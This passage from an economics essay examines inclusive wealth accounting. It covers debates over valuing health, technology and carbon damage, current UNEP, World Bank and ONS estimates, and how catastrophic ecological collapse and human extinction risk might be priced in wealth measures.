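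Hamilton suggested that people who pay to avoid death are paying to keep everything they live for, including consumption, leisure, friends, family and pleasant surroundings as well as good health. On this reading, the VSL already measures total wealth per person, so adding machines, skills and forests to the $6.36 million counts them twice. He compared the VSL to V itself, arguing that people beyond the current generation would have only a 3 percent weight in V if the average person had 35 years left and δ were 1.5 percent. That figure seems to be a mistake, because if well-being is constant, the years after the 35th carry e^(−0.015 × 35), or 59 percent, of V. The VSL may cover everything that matters to people alive now, but it leaves out most of what V is supposed to include.

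Arrow and colleagues called Solow's comparison with wages irrelevant, because the VSL measures willingness to pay for a small cut in risk. To answer Hamilton, they built a model of a person who lives through one period and survives to a second with probability π. Expected lifetime well-being is

U(C₁) + πU(C₂),

where C₁ and C₂ are consumption in the two periods. The person divides a fixed sum among consumption now, a claim to consumption later that pays out only on survival, and health spending H(π), which buys a higher chance of survival. If the claim sells at its actuarially fair price, the person chooses the same consumption, C, in both periods and buys survival until

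U(C) / U′(C) = H′(π).

The left side is the well-being from living through the second period, expressed in units of consumption, and the right side is the cost of slightly raising the chance of reaching that period. Each side equals the VSL. Health brings no comfort or pleasure of its own in this model, yet the VSL can still be very large. The authors concluded that they had not double counted and that their estimates were, if anything, too low, because they ignored relief from pain and disability.

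We think they are right about changes in wealth and Hamilton is right about its level. A longer life adds years in which to consume, while a new machine adds consumption to years that people would have lived anyway. For small changes, these are separate contributions to V, and the sustainability test depends only on their sum. But the value of the whole stock of life-years already includes the consumption that machines and skills provide, so adding the values of all three gives a total with no clear meaning, and a growth rate with that total as its denominator has the same problem.

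The model also implies a level of consumption at which life is neither good nor bad. Arrow and colleagues set annual consumption at $50,000, roughly the US average, and assumed that the value of extra consumption falls by 2 percent for each 1 percent rise in consumption. With their own figure of $392,000 for a single year of life, the neutral level is about $5,700 a year. They got about $400 because they compared one year's consumption with the VSL of $6.3 million, which is the value of a whole remaining life. They noted that $400 was close to the World Bank's absolute poverty line, but the match is a coincidence. Average income in India was only about 7 percent of the US level in the data behind their VSL estimates, so the utility function implies that an extra year of life there would be a loss. It therefore cannot be right for all five countries.

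Hamilton also doubted that longer life expectancy is an investment. It results from vaccination, less smoking, cleaner air, safer workplaces and other changes over decades. The authors replied that any increase in the services an asset can provide counts as investment, so leaving a forest alone to grow counts too. This works as a definition, but a government can't use it to identify which spending produced the gain. In 2012 they had described the health results as "suggestive and an invitation to future research".

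### Adding technology to a total that includes health

After including health in wealth, Arrow and colleagues still added the full TFP growth rate to the growth rate of wealth. For the United States, they added 1.48 percentage points to 0.18 and reported growth of 1.66 percent a year. Adding the full rate looks wrong to us because, in their 2013 derivation of the TFP adjustment, technology makes produced, human and natural capital more productive, but not health. A 1.48 percent improvement in technology is therefore worth about as much as a 1.48 percent increase in those three kinds of capital, which make up about 5 percent of total US wealth. It should add about 0.07 percentage points to the growth of total wealth.

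Adding 1.48 percent a year to wealth of $6.6 million per person implies that better technology is worth almost $98,000 a year to each American, nearly twice what that person consumes. Applied only to the roughly $300,000 of capital other than health, the same rate gives about $4,400.

The table compares the published results with our own calculation, which weights TFP growth by the share of non-health capital in 1995. All figures include health and are in percent per year.

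| Country | Before TFP | After TFP, as published | After TFP, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.18 | 1.66 | 0.25 |
| China | 0.13 | 2.84 | 0.15 |
| India | 0.17 | 2.01 | 0.18 |
| Brazil | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Venezuela | 0.05 | −2.07 | −0.13 |

The same countries pass and fail when health is included, but China drops from first place to fourth, and Brazil, which barely passed when health was excluded, now ranks first. India's figures are slightly too high in every column, because the study seems to have divided its capital stocks in both years by the 1995 population. Correcting this lowers India's first figure to about 0.15.

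### Who should be charged for carbon damage?

If a country causes a quarter of the world's emissions and suffers 1 percent of the damage, Arrow and colleagues would deduct 1 percent of world damage from its wealth. Hamilton and Clemens in 1999, and later the World Bank, would deduct 25 percent.

Hamilton defended the larger deduction by appealing to property rights. If countries have a right not to be polluted by their neighbors, each country owes compensation for the damage it does abroad and receives compensation for the damage others do to it. The compensation it receives offsets the damage from other countries, so its net cost equals all the damage it causes, at home and abroad. He pointed out that nearly every country has signed the UN climate convention, which makes states responsible for preventing damage to other states' environments.

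Arrow and colleagues replied that none of their five countries makes or receives such payments. They added that even if countries did have to pay for their emissions, Hamilton's method would miss changes in a country's wealth caused by emissions elsewhere. This second point fails if victims receive full compensation, as Hamilton assumed. The main reply is sound, because wealth is supposed to predict well-being under the institutions a country actually has. Counting the damage a country causes is useful instead for deciding who should pay.

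Most of the results change little when the carbon price varies around $50 a ton. Raising the price to $500 lowers annual wealth growth, excluding health, from 1.70 to 1.33 percent in the US, from 2.70 to 1.16 percent in India, and from 0.14 to −0.49 percent in Brazil.

Solow wondered whether measuring wealth was worthwhile, given how many uncertainties it adds to the older approach based on consumption. Arrow and colleagues answered that growth in consumption per person does not show whether the growth can continue. They conceded that people may never agree on shadow prices, and recommended publishing wealth as a range instead of a single number.

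### Where measurement stands now

The latest global wealth estimates from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) and the World Bank disagree about whether wealth per person has risen. UNEP's *Inclusive Wealth Report 2023*, which covers 163 countries from 1990 to 2019, reports that total wealth grew by 49 percent but wealth per person fell by 5 percent. Natural capital fell by more than 28 percent in total and by more than half per person. The World Bank's *The Changing Wealth of Nations 2024* reports that real wealth per person rose by 21 percent between 1995 and 2020, though it fell or barely changed in 27 of the 151 countries in the database.

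UNEP's headline numbers are inconsistent. World population grew 45 percent over the period, from 5.3 to 7.7 billion, so a 49 percent rise in total wealth implies a gain of almost 3 percent per person. The reported fall in wealth per person may come from a different way of averaging, but it would be wrong to quote it as world wealth divided by world population.

The two organizations also treat health and technology differently. UNEP counts both health and education in human capital, which made up well over half of world wealth in 2019, while natural capital made up about 18 percent. Those shares would be impossible if UNEP valued remaining years of life as the 2012 study did. UNEP also publishes an adjusted index and reports TFP growth, oil capital gains and carbon damage. The World Bank values human capital as future earnings, which come to 60 percent of total wealth. It lists no separate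 asset for health or TFP.

The World Bank now measures real wealth by averaging the growth of each asset's physical quantity, weighted by its share of total value, and updates the weights over time. This keeps price rises from counting as new wealth. But the Bank acknowledges that its method implicitly treats assets as highly substitutable, and thinks they are unlikely to remain so as natural resources become scarce. It estimates that agricultural land per person has fallen by 24 percent, timber per person by 28 percent, and the total value of marine fish stocks by more than 25 percent.

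The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) publishes inclusive accounts as official statistics still in development. Bhardwaj (2025), in *Measuring sustainable economic progress in the UK*, presented the ONS's work on inclusive wealth from 2005 to 2022. However, the ONS's *Inclusive wealth and income accounts, UK* (2025), released that December, covered only income because the wealth data were unavailable. The 2026 edition, released on 27 November, extends the accounts to 2025.

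Financial News' *ONS halves data lag on broader income measure that trails GDP* (2026) reports that gross inclusive income, which adds unpaid household work and services from nature to GDP, was about £68,800 per person in 2025, compared with £43,800 for GDP. It grew by 0.6 percent per person, while GDP grew by 0.9 percent. Net inclusive income, which allows for the loss of produced, human and natural capital, grew by 1.2 percent to about £47,000. The ONS is reviewing which household services it counts, because AI lets people do more things for themselves that they might once have paid for.

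Net income is an estimate of how much people could consume without reducing the expected value of the country's wealth. The sustainability test also requires knowing how much they actually consumed, including unpaid services, so growth in net income does not show that the UK passed. The ONS does not adjust separately for longevity or TFP, but it counts design, branding and training as capital, so some of what would otherwise appear in TFP should be counted as investment.

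The carbon dispute remains unsettled in these accounts. The ONS deducts the damage caused by the UK's own emissions, as Hamilton recommended, so falling emissions have raised net income since 2005. UNEP finds some of the largest carbon losses in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Mali, as we would expect if it deducts the damage countries suffer rather than the damage they cause.

*The Economics of Biodiversity*, the review Dasgupta led for the UK Treasury in 2021, argued that countries need inclusive measures of wealth to judge whether their development is sustainable. The ONS now describes its natural capital accounts as critical to the measures the review outlined, though it calls its valuations partial or minimum figures and leaves out some services, including flood protection. Also in 2021, the UN Secretary-General urged governments to consider UNEP's Inclusive Wealth Index as a complement or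 alternative to GDP. But the World Bank noted in 2024 that almost all countries measure GDP while few measure wealth, and that those that do generally leave out natural and human capital.

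## Can inclusive wealth account for catastrophic risk?

Most wealth accounts price nature according to what experts expect to happen, and experts rarely expect a collapse. In their 2004 study, Arrow and colleagues warned that this probably makes the prices too low. They described a shallow lake that absorbs phosphorus from sewage and farm runoff. A little phosphorus does no visible harm, but with more, algae cloud the water and the plants on the bottom disappear for lack of light. The sediment then becomes less stable and releases phosphorus, which feeds more algae. Past a critical point the process sustains itself, and the lake can turn from clear to turbid within a month.

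Wealth accounts based only on the most likely future will miss a growing danger of this kind. Suppose a country records investment of +20 in a year, but depletion that year raises the chance of an ecological collapse from 1 to 2 percent, and a collapse would cost 3,000. The most likely future still contains no collapse, but the expected loss has risen by 1 percent of 3,000, or 30. True investment is therefore −10, and lower still if people are averse to risk.

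### Small changes and large ones

The result that links wealth to V comes from calculus and holds for small changes in stocks, but a collapse is a large change that also changes the prices.

Suppose the collapse in the example destroys a forest of 100 units, each with a shadow price of 3 today. The remaining trees become more valuable as the forest shrinks, so the price rises steadily to 57 by the time the last unit goes. The loss is 300 at today's price and 5,700 at the final price, but V actually falls by 3,000, which is 100 units at an average price of 30. An accountant who used today's price would value the extra 1 percent chance of collapse at 3 instead of 30 and report investment of +17.

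The risk of a collapse is easier to price than the collapse itself. If the threshold were known, V would drop abruptly there, and the stock would have no well-defined shadow price at that point. Usually nobody knows where the threshold is or how large the next shock will be, so expected V declines gradually as the stock approaches levels that risk a collapse. The slope of that decline is the stock's shadow price. Calculating it, however, requires an estimate of how much V would fall in a collapse, which means modeling the economy on both sides of the threshold. This strengthens Smulders's objection that anyone with such a model could calculate V directly.

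### Resilience as an asset

In 2008 Mäler proposed treating a system's distance from a threshold as an asset, called resilience, with its own shadow price. Mäler and Li (2010), in *Measuring sustainability under regime shift uncertainty*, developed the theory. Let S(X, t) be the probability that a system with resilience X has not collapsed by date t, and let U₁ and U₂ be the benefits it provides before and after a collapse. If a collapse is irreversible, the price of resilience is

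q = ∫₀^∞ (∂S/∂X) (U₁ − U₂) e^(−δt) dt.

An extra unit of resilience makes survival to each later date a little more likely. The formula multiplies each increase in probability by the value of survival at that date, then adds the results across all later dates.

*Incorporating Resilience in the Assessment of Inclusive Wealth* (Walker, Pearson et al., 2009) applied this approach to the Goulburn-Broken Catchment, a farming region in south-eastern Australia. Farmers had cleared trees that had drawn water out of the ground, and irrigation added more water, so the water table rose and brought salt with it. When the water table comes within about 2 meters of the surface, the soil draws salty water upward and the land becomes nearly worthless for farming. Recovery takes decades and requires the water table to fall well below 2 meters. The region runs about 500 pumps to keep the water table from rising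 too close to the surface.

Walker and colleagues measured resilience as the distance between the water table and the 2-meter threshold. They estimated the chance of crossing the threshold from monthly records going back to 1974, and assumed that salt would destroy 90 percent of the value of dairy land and 99 percent of the value of horticultural land. One extra decimeter of resilience in 1991 was worth about $4.6 million if normal rainfall returned and $5.7 million if the drought continued. The water table fell from 3 to 3.5 meters below the surface between 1991 and 2001, so wealth rose by about $23 million under the first assumption and $29 million under the second. If the accounts had left out resilience, they would have shown no change, because Walker and colleagues held all other stocks constant. Land prices did not reflect the risk, since buyers believed that salinity was under control.

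The estimated price depends heavily on how quickly the chance of crossing the threshold declines as the water table falls. Walker and colleagues tried three versions of their formula, all of which give a 2.9 percent monthly chance of crossing when the water table is at 3 meters. With normal rainfall, the price of a decimeter ranged from $1.8 million to $4.6 million.

The 2.9 percent figure also looks too high, because it implies that the land has about a 30 percent chance of turning saline each year. Even allowing for the falling water table, we calculate that the main version of the formula gives an 85 percent chance that the land would have turned saline between 1991 and 2001, which did not happen. A lower risk would not necessarily mean a lower price, because land that is likely to last longer has more future output to protect.

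Walker and colleagues also estimated that pumping the water table down by another meter would be worth about $46 million with normal rainfall. They valued the tenth decimeter the same as the first, which applies a price for small changes to a large one. The region has other possible thresholds, including a sharp loss of animal species when native vegetation cover falls to around 30 percent, but they did not try to price several interacting thresholds at once.

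### What is a forest worth if it might burn?

The same problem arises when a statistician has to value a forest that may not last. Agarwala, Coyle and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring for the future, not the past*, supposed that a forest of size K provides benefits of P per unit each year, and that it will collapse at some unknown date within the next T years, with every date equally likely. At a discount rate r, its value is

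F = (PK/r) × [1 − (1 − e^(−rT))/(rT)].

The first term is the value of a forest that is certain to last forever, and the term in square brackets is a factor between 0 and 1 that reduces that value to account for risk. If T is 60 years, the forest has an even chance of collapsing within 30 years. At a discount rate of 4 percent, it is worth 62 percent as much as a safe forest. If new evidence shortens T to 50 years, that figure drops to 57 percent, and the accounts show a loss even though no trees have been lost.

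But the markdown can mislead an accountant who applies it to the price of each tree. It gives trees in an endangered forest a low price, which is correct only if felling them does not affect the danger to the rest. Suppose a forest of 100 units would be worth 100 if it were safe, but clearing one unit dries out the remainder and shortens T from 60 to 59 years. The marked-down price of the cleared unit is 0.62, but the value of the whole forest falls by 1.1. The true price of a unit is therefore higher than the 1 it would be in a safe forest, as Arrow and colleagues would expect when depletion increases the risk.

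Agarwala and colleagues acknowledged that their formula does not cover a loss large enough to reduce national income, such as all the forests burning at once. The risk and the income would then have to come from the same model. They also expected, but did not model, abrupt changes in shadow prices as technology and behavior shift, for example if a move to clean energy leaves fossil fuel equipment worthless.

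### Starting from a physical limit

When damage is too uncertain to estimate, an accountant can start with a limit society wants to respect and calculate the price that limit implies. Pezzey and Burke (2014) did this for carbon in *Towards a more inclusive and precautionary indicator of global sustainability*. They thought every estimate of damage at high levels of warming rested on "essentially arbitrary guesswork". In the standard version of DICE, the climate-economy model they used, uncontrolled emissions warm the world by 6.1°C over 250 years, but average well-being grows 19-fold, compared with 21-fold if warming did no harm.

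They therefore changed the model's assumptions about damage and climate until the best policy had about a two-thirds chance of keeping warming below 2°C. The World Bank had priced emissions at $24.50 per ton of carbon, in 2005 dollars. In the modified model, the price was $131 if governments controlled future emissions in the best way and $1,455 if they did not control them at all. The second price is higher because a ton emitted today does far more harm if more emissions follow it.

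Pezzey and Burke put these prices into the World Bank's measure of global saving, along with estimates for population growth and technical progress. Current well-being appeared to be sustainable if emissions were controlled, but with uncontrolled emissions saving was negative, and well-being in the modified model peaked in 2065. They tested whether the world could maintain its current level of well-being, which is in some respects a stricter test than whether V is falling.

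Pezzey and Burke chose their damage assumptions to justify the 2°C limit, so anyone who doubts the limit will also doubt the price they put on emissions. Their negative result is therefore not independent evidence that uncontrolled warming is unsustainable. The exercise shows how costly emissions must be if the limit makes sense, and that the World Bank's price was much too low to be consistent with it. They suggested that the same method might work for biodiversity loss and nitrogen pollution, but left out nuclear war, disease and asteroids.

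### Can every loss have a price?

Even with agreed probabilities, the expected value of V may not exist. Dasgupta (2008), in *Discounting climate change*, showed that large uncertainties about the future can lead the usual formula for V into ethical paradoxes, even when extreme outcomes are very unlikely. We can illustrate one way this might happen. Suppose consumption grows at an average rate g with independent random variation each year, following a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If η, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls, is greater than 1, expected V is finite only if

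δ + (η − 1)g > (η − 1)²σ²/2.

With δ at 0.1 percent, g at 1.5 percent and η at 3, expected V is finite only if σ is below about 12 percent, which is much more variation than rich countries normally experience. If σ is higher, the slim chance of ever-deepening poverty outweighs everything else and expected V is minus infinity whatever society does, so it makes no sense to ask whether V is falling.

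Dasgupta returned to risk in *The Economics of Biodiversity* (Dasgupta 2024), the book edition of his review for the UK Treasury. He began the chapter on risk by admitting that his framework had so far included only "the briefest of looks" at it. The chapter covers when to stop business as usual and the value of keeping options open, and ends with a two-page annex, *Catastrophes and Ambiguities*. In an earlier chapter, *Nature as an Asset*, he compared biodiversity to a diversified portfolio, because a variety of species makes nature's yield less uncertain. A species can therefore be valuable as insurance even if it contributes little in an average year.

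Critics of the review most disliked the comparison with finance. Spash and Hache (2021), in *The Dasgupta Review deconstructed*, objected to treating the protection of nature as a problem of asset management, with accounting prices to correct a poor allocation of capital. In their view, pricing a wetland and a factory in the same currency implies that enough factories could make up for losing the wetland, which hides the fact that some things have no substitute.

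Dasgupta answers the technical part of this objection as he answered Daly, by arguing that shadow prices reflect how hard an asset is to replace. He doesn't deny that some things are irreplaceable. In the 2020 interim report for *The Economics of Biodiversity*, his team described many of the ecosystem services that support life as irreplaceable. They also warned that the Amazon, which had lost 20 percent of its original area, might turn from rainforest into savannah.

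He also does not think prices provide the whole case for conservation. In Literary Hub's *The Repugnance of Human Extinction*, an excerpt from his book *On Natural Capital*, he called it a mistake to defend the protection of species "solely on instrumental grounds". He wrote that arguments from usefulness have a role, but that people should also ask whether they could live comfortably with having destroyed a whole habitat for immediate gratification.

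This answers the charge that the theory assumes easy substitution, but Spash and Hache still have a strong practical point. If a loss would be irreversible and nobody can estimate its price, a published total that includes a guess may be more misleading than one that excludes the asset and reports it separately. A physical limit seems safer to us in such cases, and accountants can still derive a price from it, as Pezzey and Burke did.

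### The risk of extinction

Human extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would be left to benefit from the remaining assets. We know of no published wealth account that prices this risk. The calculations that follow are our own.

Suppose that well-being is constant at U for as long as people exist, that extinction counts as zero, and that the risk of extinction is h per year. The chance that people still exist s years from now is e^(−hs), so expected V is

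V = ∫₀^∞ U e^(−(δ+h)s) ds = U/(δ + h).

If h is 0.1 percent, humanity has about a 90 percent chance of surviving the next century. Halving h to 0.05 percent raises V by 33 percent if δ is 0.1 percent, but by only 3 percent if δ is 1.5 percent. At the higher rate, most of V comes from the next several decades, which humanity will probably survive anyway. δ therefore largely determines whether preventing extinction counts as a large investment or a modest one.

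In this formula h has the same effect as δ, and some economists discount future well-being only because humanity might not survive. The Stern Review, a 2006 report on climate change for the UK government, used an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year for this purpose. An accountant whose discount rate already includes this risk should not add h again, but should raise the rate when the risk rises. The 2012 study used a discount rate of 5 percent throughout, so it could not have reflected a change in the risk this way.

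The per-person test has a deeper problem. It relies on dynamic average utilitarianism, which divides total well-being by the number of people, discounting both. With constant well-being and a constant population N, the extinction risk appears in both halves of the fraction:

V = ∫₀^∞ N U e^(−(δ+h)s) ds / ∫₀^∞ N e^(−(δ+h)s) ds = U.

The average stays at U whatever h is, because a higher risk reduces the expected number of lives but leaves the people who do live as well off as before. The imagined chooser behind the formula does not know when they will be born but assumes they will be, so they lose nothing if other people never exist.

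If well-being changes over time, the average does respond to h, but not always in the right direction. Suppose well-being starts at U and changes by a fixed amount b each year, so that the average is U + b/(δ + h). A higher risk of extinction lowers the average when life is getting better, because fewer people are likely to reach the better years. But it raises the average when life is getting worse, so the greater danger would count as an improvement under the test.

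Health capital could capture part of the loss from extinction, namely the deaths of everyone alive at the time. But statisticians estimate health capital from past death rates, which do not reflect the risk of a catastrophe that has not happened. Even an estimate that included this risk would leave out everyone who might have lived later.

### Dasgupta on extinction

Dasgupta chaired the management committee of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk from 2014 to 2022. In its notice *Prof. Dasgupta to lead UK Govt Review of the Economics of Biodiversity*, the centre warned that biodiversity loss could trigger wider catastrophic shifts in ecosystems. The chapter on well-being across generations in Dasgupta's review has a section called "The Repugnance of Existential Risks". He returned to the subject in *On Natural Capital* (US edition, January 2026), which he described as a non-technical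 version of the review.

In the excerpt published by Literary Hub, Dasgupta wrote that humanity now risks causing its own extinction, a danger it did not face in the past. He thinks risks that people create, including climate change and biodiversity loss, are morally more serious than natural ones, such as the event that caused a mass extinction 66 million years ago. In his view, emitting even a billion tons of carbon today raises the risk of extinction, though perhaps only very slightly. V cannot reflect the moral difference between human-made and natural risks, because a given h lowers V by the same amount whatever the cause.

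Dasgupta also found something "cold and impersonal" in measuring extinction only by the well-being of people who would never exist. He drew instead on Jonathan Schell's book about nuclear war, *The Fate of the Earth*. Schell argued that our own lives would lose some of their value if we learned that nobody would come after us. An artist works partly for people who will see the work later, and Dasgupta extended the point to parents, who hope their children will carry on their values and family practices. He described each generation as a trustee that receives assets from the one before and passes them on.

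If Schell is right, people who know about a higher risk of extinction are already worse off, so U falls as h rises. The averaged V would then fall too, even though it gives no weight to the lives that might never begin. Measuring the effect would require evidence of how much people's lives now depend on expecting others to live after them. Neither Schell's argument nor Dasgupta's excerpt gives a number.
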